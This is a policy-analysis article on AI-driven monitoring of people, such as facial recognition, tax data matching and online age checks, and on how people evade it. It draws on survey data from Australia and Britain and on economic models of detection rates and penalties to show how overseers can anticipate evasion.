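# How People Evade AI Monitoring, and How to Design Oversight That Keeps Their Trust

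## What AI monitoring is and how it works

AI monitoring is the automated collection and analysis of data about people to detect particular conduct, such as car theft, undeclared income or the sharing of child abuse images, or a particular status, such as being under sixteen or having skipped a court date. Police forces, tax authorities, benefit agencies, social media companies and employers all use it. When the output leads to a penalty, an investigation or a refusal, the system is an AI enforcement system, and people who could lose something because of it have a reason to change what they do.

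Some of those changes are what the operator hoped for, such as a thief giving up or a trader declaring all her takings. Others leave the operator with worse information than before, or drive people away from services they are entitled to. Which kind dominates depends a good deal on how the monitoring system works.

### Four stages, followed through one system

Most monitoring systems have four stages. The operator collects data, links it to existing records, scores or matches the result, and acts on it. Live facial recognition, which British police use in the street, completes all four in moments.

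The police first film everyone who walks past, often with a camera on top of a van. Software then finds each face and translates its features into a numerical template, according to a briefing from POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology. At this stage, the police don't yet know who the person is.

Linking connects a stranger's face to a record. The police bring a watchlist drawn from national databases, with a template for each person on it. The list includes people who are not fugitives. In May 2024 a court gave a man a suspended sentence for harassment and stalking, and barred him from using software that hides browsing history. That order put him on the watchlist. Fourteen months later a camera in Lewisham picked him out, officers found a private browsing application, and he went to prison, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping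 to make the capital safer* (2025). His face alone could not have justified the stop, which depended on the link to his court record.

In the scoring stage, the software gives each pair of templates a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ignores every score below a threshold. London's Metropolitan Police never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. With a lower threshold, police would find more of the people on the list but also stop more people who aren't on it. National police guidance tells forces to set the threshold "with care", but Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* found no law that fixes it. The sociologist Gary Marx writes in *Techno-Fallacies of the Information Age* that red-light cameras likewise find more "violators"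 when the grace period after the light changes is shorter. The number of offenders a system finds therefore depends partly on its settings, and an auditor who doesn't know the settings can't interpret the number.

In the last step, the system alerts officers near the camera to a match, and they decide whether to stop the person. It deletes the images of people who match nobody. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the London force recorded ten false alerts. Officers let four of those people walk on and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, described his stop as "intimidating" and "aggressive" in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

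The human check is weaker in the slower version of the technology, in which police search a still from CCTV or a phone against a database of more than 16.5 million facial records. UK forces ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. These figures come from the police inspectorate, as reported in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The software lists the most similar faces it holds, whether or not the right one is among them, so the 74 per cent does not show how often it found the right person. The inspectors also found officers who had relied on a possible match without enough other checks.

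### The main kinds in use in 2026

Face matching is growing quickly. London's cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025, and 1,010 arrests followed, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. In November 2026 the Home Office announced a dedicated law and a watchdog that can seek injunctions against police forces, on top of money to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*).

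Automated plate readers photograph passing vehicles. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, told the Washington Post in August 2026 that it ran more than 120,000 cameras and recorded roughly 20 billion plate scans a month, or about 5,500 per camera per day. Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras, reproduces the company's figures. The camera count is plausible, since SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that volunteers had mapped some 133,000 plate readers from all makers by the same month, about 110,000 of them Flock's. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* says the cameras collect only the plate, the time, the place and the look of the car, not names or addresses. That is true of the cameras, but an officer with access to vehicle registrations can then put a name to the plate. Raleigh credits the system with 87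 recovered stolen vehicles and 92 cases cleared by arrest in 2025. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents of misuse across the country.

Tax matching compares what people declare with what others report about them. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has run a system called Connect since 2010, which checks tax returns against data from banks, card companies and the registers of companies and land. Crowe's *HMRCs AI ambitions* notes HMRC's assurance that caseworkers, not AI, will make the final decisions. Connect supported 540,000 compliance cases in 2024–25, which brought in about £4.6 billion, according to GHLD's *Connect boosts HMRC compliance yield* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that a year later HMRC credited AI and data analytics more broadly with helping to secure £10 billion, in a year when all its compliance work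 yielded £50.2 billion. Neither sum shows what the same staff would have found without the software. Benefit agencies use the same method on welfare claims, checking a claimant's stated income or household against payroll and other official records.

Message scanning looks for child abuse images in emails and chats. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of such images, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). In the European Union, companies need a special legal permission to scan, which lets Microsoft search Outlook, Google search Gmail and Meta search Instagram, according to the Austrian newspaper Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026). The permission lapsed on 3 April 2026 and, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), returned in July. During an earlier lapse, which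 began in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse almost certainly did not fall that much, so the drop roughly indicates how much of the recorded abuse was visible only because companies were scanning.

Age checks estimate or verify whether a user is old enough for a service. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* reports that these checks led to the removal of about 4.7 million accounts in Australia in the first half of December 2025. Workplace tracking software logs keystrokes, screens, messages, locations or pauses, and often reduces them to a score for a manager.

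### What AI changes for both sides

Tax inspectors could always compare a return with a bank statement, but this took time, so the authority checked only a small number of people. Software removes much of that limit. It reads documents, photographs and free text that once needed a person, and it links records held in separate places. HMRC's files, for example, are scattered across old systems, and it has signed a £175 million deal with Quantexa to connect them with one another and with outside data, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Once checking one more person costs next to nothing, an operator has little financial reason to check only the people it already suspects.

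AI also helps people evade monitoring. Forging a convincing invoice, payslip, reference or photograph used to take some skill, but generative AI can now produce one in seconds for almost no money. Checks that rely on documents supplied by the person being checked are therefore less reliable than they were. Third-party data, meaning records about a person supplied by someone else, such as a bank, employer or payment company, are more reliable because the person does not prepare them. HMRC will get more of this data from 2027/28, when firms that hold account and card-sales information will have new duties to report it, according to KPMG.

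### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people

A false positive is a person or event that the system wrongly flags. The number of false positives depends on the system's accuracy and just as much on how rare the offence is, though people tend to forget the second factor.

Suppose one person in a thousand commits some offence in a city of one million people. A detector catches 99 per cent of the 1,000 offenders and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 999,000 people. It therefore flags 990 offenders and 9,990 innocent people. About 91 per cent of the people it flags are innocent, because there are so many more innocent people than offenders in the city.

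In general, if *p* is the share of people who offend, *s* the share of offenders whom the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent people whom it wrongly flags, then the guilty share of those flagged is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing *f* and *p* in the invented city gives this, with *s* fixed at 99 per cent:

| Offenders in the population | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share of the list |
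|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold can make an unreliable detector useful, but if the improved detector is then used to look for an offence that is a hundred times rarer, about the same share of its flags will be wrong as before.

Face matching in London produced few false alerts in 2024–25, although opponents sometimes use this arithmetic to argue against the technology. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts that year were true. The system wrongly flagged about one face in 300,000 and correctly recognised roughly one passer-by in 1,500 as someone on the list, so only half a per cent of alerts were false.

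However, the London figures have weaknesses that the headline rate doesn't show. A "true" alert means that the person was on the watchlist, which includes people the police only want to check, like the man in Lewisham. The year's 962 arrests were fewer than half the number of alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force calls the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased, but 2025 tests of an algorithm that police commonly use to search still images found more false positives for Black and Asian faces. The alerts also don't include people on the watchlist who walked past unrecognised.

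A low false-positive rate also doesn't make a system worth having. London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced a single false match, a rate at least as good as the one in the streets above. The trial led directly to no arrests, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At the port of Holyhead in November 2025, a three-day deployment scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alert, according to the official log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. We can't tell from the log whether nobody on the watchlist took the ferry that week, the camera missed someone who did, or someone heard about the camera and went another way.

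### How one person might respond

Colin, an invented plasterer, works for himself in a country where the tax authority checks returns against card sales and bank deposits. He can comply by declaring everything. He can hide a job by leaving it out of his books. He can claim expenses he never had, which is distortion (giving a monitor false or misleading data). Or he can steer his customers from cards to cash, which is displacement (moving an activity to a place or channel that nobody monitors).

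All three are forms of evasion, which means acting so that a monitor fails to record or recognise what it is meant to catch. Tax lawyers use the word only for a crime, but this wider sense includes lawful acts. In Britain, for example, people may generally cover their faces near a police camera unless a special order against disguises is in force.

Now suppose Colin hurts his back. He qualifies for a disability benefit but doesn't apply, because the agency would keep his bank details and he isn't sure who else would see them. Staying away from an institution because it keeps records is withdrawal, which sociologists call system avoidance. The term applies whether Colin has undeclared cash to worry about or his books are perfect. He also skips a peaceful demonstration because a camera van will be parked beside it. This is a chilling effect, in which someone gives up lawful conduct for fear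 of being recorded or penalised.

Colin's beliefs about Connect matter as much as what it does. The accountancy firm Crowe lists social media among Connect's sources, but another firm, GHLD, reports that HMRC says Connect doesn't monitor social media. If accountancy firms give conflicting accounts, a plasterer like Colin will probably guess what Connect monitors and act on that guess.

Most of this looks the same to the authority. If Colin's card sales fall, the cause might be cash in hand, a bad back or a slow year. Changes in crime statistics can be just as hard to explain. During a pilot of fixed face-matching cameras in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, the police reported 10.5 per cent less crime in the area than a year before. The cameras may well have prevented some crime, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether they did, whether crime moved to the next district, or whether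 it would have fallen anyway.

### The questions an overseer has to answer

Someone deciding whether to approve, amend or reject such a system has to answer five questions in a fixed order, because each answer helps answer the next question.

1. How will people respond? Colin had half a dozen options, and a different system would have given him different ones.
2. How many will respond in each way? Part of the answer lies in the expected penalty, which is the probability that the system catches a person multiplied by what that person then loses.
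3. What will those responses do to the data, both the monitor's own and any other statistics that rely on the same people's cooperation?
4. How much monitoring do the benefits justify, once the estimate of those benefits allows for evasion, withdrawal and false positives?
5. Which safeguards does that amount of monitoring need? One candidate is a firewall, a legal or technical barrier that keeps data collected for one purpose from serving another. A firewall between the benefit agency and the tax authority might have been enough to get Colin to apply.

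## Listing the ways people can respond

Colin the plasterer's options were easy to list because he is invented. For a real system, somebody has to list people's options before it starts, when nobody has yet responded to it. Most of us would write down whichever trick was last in the news, which can leave out more common ones. For online age checks, that trick would be the VPN, software that hides a user's location. Three months into Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, only about one child in thirty in the regulator's survey said that a VPN had helped them keep an account. Far more still had one because no platform had asked how old they were.

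A more reliable method is to work out what each group of people could do at each of the system's four stages (collecting, linking, scoring and acting). A checklist of moves that people have made against other systems helps to fill the gaps. Beside each entry, the overseer notes who could do it, how much money or effort it would take, whether it is lawful and what trace it would leave in the operator's data. Some moves leave no trace, and identifying them before launch helps the overseer avoid mistaking a lack of traces for success.

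### Marx's moves and the watchers' replies

In 2003 Gary Marx, the sociologist quoted earlier on red-light cameras, published a list of eleven moves that people make against surveillance. His *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (2009) revises the list and adds a twelfth, "explaining and contesting". Marx collected the moves from drug tests, lie detectors, speed traps and workplaces, and he argues that there are few of them even though the settings vary enormously. If he is right, how people responded to drug tests is a fair guide to how they will respond to face matching.

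| Effect | Marx's moves | Possible form at an online age check |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | *Discovering* whether and how the monitor works; *blocking* its access to data; *piggybacking* on someone who qualifies | Watching on an older sister's account |
| Distortion | *Switching* in a genuine result that belongs to someone else; *distorting* the input so that the result misleads; *masking* one's identity or location with a false one | A parent's ID, a false birth date, a VPN |
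| Displacement | *Avoiding* the times, places and channels under watch | Moving to a site with no check |
| Refusal | *Refusing* to go along with the monitoring; *breaking* the device; *explaining and contesting* a bad result; *counter-surveillance*, or watching the watchers | Ignoring the request, or appealing against a wrong age estimate |
| Cooperation | *Cooperating*, in the sense of colluding with someone on the monitor's side | A parent who helps the child through |

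The five groups, which are not Marx's own, sort his moves by what happens to the record. Hiding leaves a gap, distortion leaves a false entry, and displacement leaves an accurate record of a place people have left. Some moves fit these groups imperfectly. Discovering comes before all the other moves and may just as well end in compliance. A VPN both conceals the user's real location and supplies a false one. Cooperation here means nearly the opposite of complying, as in Marx's example of a supervisor who warns a worker that a drug test is coming.

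Marx also lists how the watchers respond. They improve the technology, make checks random or repeated so that nobody can plan around them, combine several methods, or bring in new rules and penalties. Cycling's "biological passport", introduced in 2008, is an example of improved technology. Testers had been looking for each new drug as it appeared. The passport let them compare a rider's results with his earlier ones, so they no longer needed to know what he had taken.

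An overseer's list should therefore go at least one step further and include the operator's probable reply to each move and who that reply would burden. For example, an operator can defeat a false birth date by demanding photo ID, but would then have to ask every adult for a passport or driving licence. Marx mentions screening systems that keep out suspect people in advance, "even at a cost of excluding some good apples".

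### What Scott, Brunton and Nissenbaum, and Milan add

Marx deliberately leaves out campaigns, boycotts and court cases, and he does not estimate how common each move is. Other writers fill some of these gaps.

In the 1970s the political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian village where poor farmers were in conflict with rich landowners but did not revolt. In his book about the village, *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he reported that the villagers understood their position but did not accept it. They resisted through foot-dragging, petty theft and attacks on the landowners' reputations, each acting alone and mostly out of sight. He wrote that thousands of such acts together may "make an utter shambles of the policies" of those in charge. The law professor Elizabeth Joh draws on Scott's book in *Privacy Protests* (2013).

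Silence in a public consultation is poor evidence of consent. The responses most worth watching for may also be mundane. An operator watching for a few skilled evaders could miss a hundred thousand people who each leave one box blank.

In 2013, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum described obfuscation as feeding a system misleading data so that the true data lose their value. Stefania Milan's *Resistance in the data-driven society* (2024) gives the example of shoppers who swap loyalty cards. Every purchase is real, so the shop's sales totals stay correct, but its profile of each customer becomes wrong. Because the same act can ruin one use of a dataset without affecting another, the list should include which uses each response affects.

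Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation as redress for people with no other protection, and say that it "disproportionately aids the weak against the strong". That seems fair for shoppers, but it is less convincing where the data are also used to detect fraud, because fraudsters benefit from other people's noise without making any themselves.

Milan sorts resistance into six tactics. Self-defence (such as encrypted messaging), subversion (such as sabotage, leaks or polluting the data) and avoidance (such as boycotts or leaving a platform) are defensive. The other three, literacy, counter-imagination and advocacy campaigning, aim to change social norms and the way people think about data. These three also belong on an overseer's list because people who dislike a system may get it changed instead of evading it. In 2014, an outcry over Facebook's strict real-name rule, notably on behalf of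 transgender users who feared using their legal names, forced the company to accommodate them.

Milan's scheme shows what people want better than it predicts what will happen to the data. For instance, it counts hiding one's face from a camera as avoidance, but masking and blocking in general as self-defence. Milan also finds political intent even in everyday acts of resistance. Activists may have such intent, but a thirteen-year-old who lies about her birthday probably just wants to see her friends' posts.

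These lists all come from studies of resistance, so none of them includes people who simply comply, and they barely cover chilling effects or withdrawal. An overseer has to add these responses, or the finished list will imply that everyone resists.

### When evasion is a protest

Joh starts by observing that a drug dealer and a civil libertarian may take exactly the same precautions, such as using prepaid phones, paying in cash and encrypting their messages. She uses "privacy protests" to mean lawful steps that people take against police surveillance for reasons unrelated to crime. Those reasons can include political beliefs, bad experiences with the police, or paranoia. Poor people often rely on prepaid phones and cash because they have no alternative, so a rule that treats these things as suspicious will catch them too, even though they are not protesting.

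American courts have mostly ignored the difference. In 1995 Sam Wardlow ran when police cars drove through a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. Officers caught him, searched him and found a handgun. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that his unprovoked flight in a high-crime area had given them enough suspicion to stop him. Joh concedes that Wardlow did have something to hide, which makes him an awkward example for her argument. But she argues that the officers couldn't have known that when he ran, and that people also run from the police because they fear or dislike them.

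The police can reasonably reply that almost anything has an innocent explanation, so an officer who waited until none was left would never stop anyone. A stop lets the officer find out whether the explanation is innocent, and it doesn't convict anyone. A Wisconsin court held in 1990 that an officer who sees someone flee "cannot ignore the inference that criminal activity may well be afoot". Investigators trying to prevent a terrorist attack may have no suspect, only patterns of odd behaviour. Even Joh accepts that some steps, such as having skin grafted onto one's fingertips, are hard to explain innocently.

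How much this reply justifies depends on how many innocent people take the same step, as the formula for false positives in the previous section shows. Suppose that one person in a hundred commits some offence, and that 80 per cent of offenders and 20 per cent of everyone else use encrypted messaging. About 4 per cent of the people who use it are then offenders. That is four times the share in the population, so using encryption is evidence of an offence, but acting on it alone would mean being wrong 96 times in 100. The evidence weakens as more people adopt encryption to protest for privacy, and if innocent use doubles to 40 per cent, the offenders' share falls to 2 per cent.

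In New York, for example, police made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011, and Joh reports that just over half were based on "furtive movement". Officers immediately released 88 per cent of all the people they stopped. That figure covers stops made for any reason, but since more than half were for furtive movement, such movement can hardly have been a reliable sign of guilt.

It seems reasonable, then, to investigate evasion further when few innocent people would act the same way, but not to penalize someone for evasion alone. Joh wants courts to demand more specific grounds for suspicion and officers to check innocent explanations first. She also wants police departments to tell officers how often each profile has worked. An AI enforcement system could provide these success rates more easily than a police force, since it can log every alert that evasion triggered and the outcome.

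Joh adds that widespread privacy protest may reveal a serious lack of trust in an institution. An operator who treats all such protest as crime misses this warning sign. The unjustified stops that result can also make witnesses less willing to help.

### Australia's ban: many children did nothing

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law does not penalise children or their parents, so a child who evades it risks little more than losing the account. Children gave false ages, borrowed IDs, used VPNs and moved to other apps, as expected, but the proportions would have surprised most people.

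eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which the Australian regulator produced with advice from Stanford University's Social Media Lab, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. It compares their answers shortly before the ban with those they gave in March and April 2026. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. About 37 per cent of all the children had an account both times, and 13 per cent went from having one to having none. Most of this second group carried on using the platforms without an account, which the law allows. Only 3 per cent of the children had lost their accounts and also stayed off the platforms for the previous four weeks.

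The survey asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and let them give several reasons. Half said a platform hadn't yet asked them to verify their age. None of the lists includes this, and the closest move in Marx's list is refusal, but these children had nothing to refuse. An overseer's list therefore needs an entry for people the system never reaches, or the operator will attribute its own failures to the public's ingenuity.

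Another 37.1 per cent had an account that gave their age as 16 or over. The regulator counts this as children bypassing the rule, and it is clearly distortion, but some children may have entered the false birth date years before the ban, to get past the minimum age of 13 that many platforms already set. In 18.2 per cent of cases, the platform's age check got the child's age wrong. Children may have contributed to some of those errors, since eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms let them repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted.

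Deliberate workarounds were less common. Twelve per cent mentioned methods such as make-up or someone else's ID, 10.9 per cent had help from a parent, 8.5 per cent had opened a new account after losing one, and 7.4 per cent had used a VPN. These figures are a poor guide to what children would do under a stricter system because, as eSafety points out, they hardly needed workarounds when it was so easy to keep an account. If the platforms begin to check everyone, some of the children who have so far done nothing will have to choose between complying and evading.

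There were also signs of displacement. The share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator did not list as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent, and the share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. However, the survey has no comparison group of children outside the ban, the children were a few months older by the second round, and eSafety says it can't tell displacement from ordinary changes in taste. More surprisingly, among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. The survey does not show why, though children who have heard about the ban have an obvious reason not to mention their use.

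The count of closed accounts makes the ban look much more effective. After closing an initial 4.7 million accounts, platforms had blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But a child can have several accounts. About a third of the children who had an account before the ban said they had since lost at least one, and many of them still had another.

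The survey also doesn't prove that any platform broke the law. According to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, the regulator has to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, and finding children with accounts isn't enough to show that. In July 2026, FBC News reported that eSafety still had concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and that the government planned to double the maximum penalty.

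### Britain's age checks: how many children got round them

Britain's rules, in force since 25 July 2025, restrict content more than accounts. Services that carry pornography or certain other harmful material must keep under-18s away from it with a strong age check, such as estimating age from a face or matching a photo ID. Typing in a birth date is not enough. The government has also announced a social media ban for under-16s, which it expects to introduce in spring 2027.

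Estimates of how many children get round the checks vary about tenfold, mainly because they measure different things. Most of the figures below come from BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 children. The lowest comes from the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

| What children aged 11 to 17 said they had done | Share | Source |
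|---|---|---|
| Used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people | 5% | Ofcom |
| Ever used a tool that changes their apparent location to pass an age check | 10% | BMG Research |
| Ever posed as someone else to pass one | 24% | BMG Research |
| Ever got round any age check, including a tick box | 39% | BMG Research |
| Ever chosen a site, app or game because it had no check or an easy one | 53% | BMG Research |

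A minister could truthfully quote the first row as evidence that the policy is a success, and an opponent could just as truthfully quote the last row against it. The 39 per cent includes children who once ticked a box to say they were 13, which has little to do with the new law. Only 45 per cent of children had ever encountered one of the stronger checks. The 5 per cent counts only VPN use, and Ofcom warns that children may under-report such behaviour. More children may also be able to evade the checks than have done so. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* cites research by the regulator in which 16 per cent of children thought they could get past an age gate, although only 5 per cent said they had done it.

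The last row, displacement, is the largest. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14, which gives better evidence on this than surveys do. In a month, 8 per cent of them visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and most visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that the checks often turned them away. But the other half reached sites without checks, and 121 of the 257 sites the panel visited had none. One 14-year-old boy visited a single pornography site in the study's first phase, before the rules, and 25 in the second.

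### Adults, children and the VPN surge

Adults can lawfully see this material if they prove their age, but many don't want to do so. In an Ofcom survey, about eight in ten current and former viewers of online pornography were uncomfortable about using a credit card to show their age. An adult who uses a VPN for this reason is close to Joh's privacy protester, although he objects to a check by a company, not the police. The check is meant to catch children, so he is not hiding anything it was designed to detect. An adult who gives up a lawful site to avoid handing over his details shows a chilling effect. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47 per cent of adults said they had watched less pornography since the rules began, though not necessarily for that reason.

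Sites can observe these responses only as changes in traffic. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that visits to popular pornography sites dropped as soon as the checks began. By January 2026, Ofcom's estimate of daily visitors across some 21,000 adult sites had fallen by about a third. The share of people who stopped visiting may differ, because the estimate counts a person once for each site. A man who used to visit three sites a day and now proves his age to one and drops the others appears as two lost visitors. The data also miss people whose VPN was already running when they arrived, and they do not distinguish adults from children.

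Compliance is hard to count for similar reasons. The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, but one person may have completed several. On average, 57.8 per cent of those who completed a check were judged old enough. The rest included adults, because many services set the threshold for face estimates above 18 and ask adults who look younger than that for further proof.

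The VPN surge was brief. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain doubled to around 1.5 million after the rules began but had fallen to 900,000 by November 2025, according to Ofcom figures that BMG Research cites. Four-fifths of the increase had gone within about four months. Completed checks also peaked in August, though Ofcom thinks the later fall is largely because sites remember people who have already passed.

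Displacement seems to be lasting longer. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks, up from 41 the previous August. But the number has been slipping since January as sites without checks gain visitors and climb into the top 100. Two American studies that Ofcom cites, *Are you 18?* by Agarwal and colleagues (2026) and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), also found that users moved from sites with checks to sites without them. An overseer watching only the VPN figures would have concluded in November that evasion was dying down.

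Those figures are also a poor guide to VPNs on laptops or home routers. They come from Apptopia, a firm that tracks mobile apps, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*. A fall in app users could mean that people gave up, passed the check, found a site without one or switched to another kind of VPN. The figures also don't show how many of the users were children. In the BMG Research survey, 29 per cent of the children who had used a VPN said they had started seven to twelve months earlier, a period that includes July 2025. That is about 5 per cent a month, compared with nearly 4 per cent a month in the period that followed, so children were probably part of the surge but not all of it.

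Even a perfect count of children with VPNs would overstate evasion. Their most common reason for using one was to keep their online activity private (30 per cent), and a quarter wanted to watch videos from other countries. Among current users, 43 per cent said a parent was paying for the VPN. Only 22 per cent of the children who had used a VPN said they did so to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, and 18 per cent said they did so to see restricted material on platforms they already used. Even if no child gave both answers, a site that treated every child with a VPN as a rule-breaker would be wrong about six in ten of them.

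## Estimating how many people will evade

The Australian and British surveys counted evasion after the rules took effect. Someone voting on a proposed system needs a forecast, and those percentages won't provide one. Few Australian children used a VPN, largely because most of those with accounts could keep them without one. Tighter checks would change which option is easiest, and therefore the percentages. A forecast has to start from what people would give up and gain by choosing each option on the overseer's list.

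### Becker's expected penalty

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice like any other, in which a person offends if the gain is larger than the expected penalty (the chance of being caught times the loss). Suppose Colin, the plasterer, can save £300 by leaving a job out of his books, but would lose £1,200 in back tax and fines if the tax authority found out. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, his expected penalty is £120, so he hides the job. He stops once the chance passes 25 per cent, because a quarter of £1,200 is £300.

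Raising detection from 5 to 20 per cent doesn't change what Colin does, but raising it from 20 to 30 per cent makes him honest. His decision depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by his loss if caught, so the authority could also make him honest by leaving detection at 10 per cent and raising that loss to just over £3,000.

This sum leaves out the effort that evasion and honesty each take. Forging an invoice takes effort, but so does registering a business, keeping receipts or getting a qualification. A forecast has to include this effort because AI is changing how much of it evasion and honesty require.

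### People who change their data to suit a classifier

A classifier is software that sorts people into groups, such as "accept" and "refuse". Strategic classification is the study of how people change their data to get the result they want from a classifier. The operator sets the rule first and people respond to it, so a sensible operator anticipates their responses when choosing the rule.

In the basic model, as set out in *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025), acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and altering one's data takes more effort the further one moves it. People alter their data if they can reach the pass mark with less than 1 unit of effort, and they stop once they reach it. Evaders therefore cluster at the pass mark, and their number depends on how many people started within reach of it. In one example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and people above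 zero deserve acceptance. If everyone is willing to shift their score by up to one point, the quarter of the population between −1 and 0 will alter their data to be accepted.

Alkarmi and colleagues study a classifier that may decline to decide. Suppose the software accepts only scores of 1 or more and refers everything between −1 and 1 to a person. Undeserving people can no longer reach the threshold, but deserving people between 0 and 1 have to exaggerate to be accepted automatically, and the researchers assume that they do. A quarter of the population still alters its data, but they are different people. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the option to abstain, used optimally, never leaves the operator worse off, because the operator could always choose not to use it. Their measure of loss doesn't include the effort that deserving people spend on exaggerating. They also treat a referral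 as worthless to the applicant, whereas a fair and quick human review would give deserving people less reason to exaggerate.

### The audit model, worked through

If the scoring rule is the operator's only tool, a fact that is informative but easy to fake has to count for less, or for nothing, which hurts the honest people it would have helped. But operators can also check claims, as lenders do when they verify incomes and tax authorities do when they audit returns. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds this second tool. A few earlier models included audits, but this one lets the operator set a separate detection rate for each kind of claim, as well as a penalty.

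Suppose Colin wants a loan from a lender that scores applicants on income, a trade qualification and the savings they report. Getting the loan is worth 1 to him, and all other numbers are in the same units. He falls short of the pass mark but could reach it honestly by earning the qualification, which would cost 0.6 in time and fees. Inflating his savings would cost 0.2 and inflating his income 0.3. If the lender catches him, he loses the loan and incurs a penalty worth another 1, for a total loss of 2.

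He fakes a claim if the cost of faking it, plus the detection probability times the loss, is below the cost of honest compliance.

| Detection rate for each claim | Total cost of faking savings | Total cost of faking income | Cost of the honest route | Colin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.6 | Fakes his savings |
| 20% | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.6 | On the threshold |
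| 40% | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.6 | Earns the qualification |

If *h* is the burden of honest compliance, *f* the burden of faking and *L* the loss if caught, the threshold is (*h* − *f*) / *L*. For savings, this is (0.6 − 0.2) / 2, or 20 per cent. For income, it is 15 per cent, because income is more trouble to fake.

The lender has to check both claims often enough. If it checks 40 per cent of savings claims but only 5 per cent of income claims, Colin inflates his income for a total of 0.4, which is still less than qualifying would take. False savings claims would fall, but Colin would be no more honest. When there are many claims to check, people can each fake different ones, and the number of inspections is fixed, no known algorithm efficiently finds the best allocation in every case.

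The formula also assumes that the honest route is worth taking. Suppose the qualification cost 1.3, more than the loan is worth. If Colin didn't fake it, he would give up on the loan, so the threshold becomes (1 − 0.2) / 2, or 40 per cent. Checks above that level would make him give up rather than comply. A benefit agency that sees false claims fall after an audit campaign can't tell from that number alone whether people started complying or stopped applying.

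The model also helps explain why people may be honest with one institution and not with another. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that people with identical costs can fake where checks are few, as in education, and comply where there are many, as in lending. An overseer can therefore learn little from another system's evasion rate without knowing how often that system caught people and what happened to those it caught.

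### What cheaper fakes do to the threshold

If generative AI cuts the cost of faking a savings statement from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold rises to (0.6 − 0.05) / 2, or 27.5 per cent. If a lender had been deterring Colin with a detection rate of 20 per cent and kept that rate, he would fake again, at a total cost of 0.45.

Detection is also harder to achieve than the formula suggests, because inspectors miss some of the fakes they check. If they recognise half of them, a 20 per cent detection rate means inspecting 40 per cent of claims, and 27.5 per cent means inspecting 55 per cent. If AI also makes the fakes so convincing that inspectors recognise only a quarter of them, a 27.5 per cent detection rate would mean inspecting 110 per cent of claims, which is impossible. The lender would need better evidence, such as third-party data from Colin's bank.

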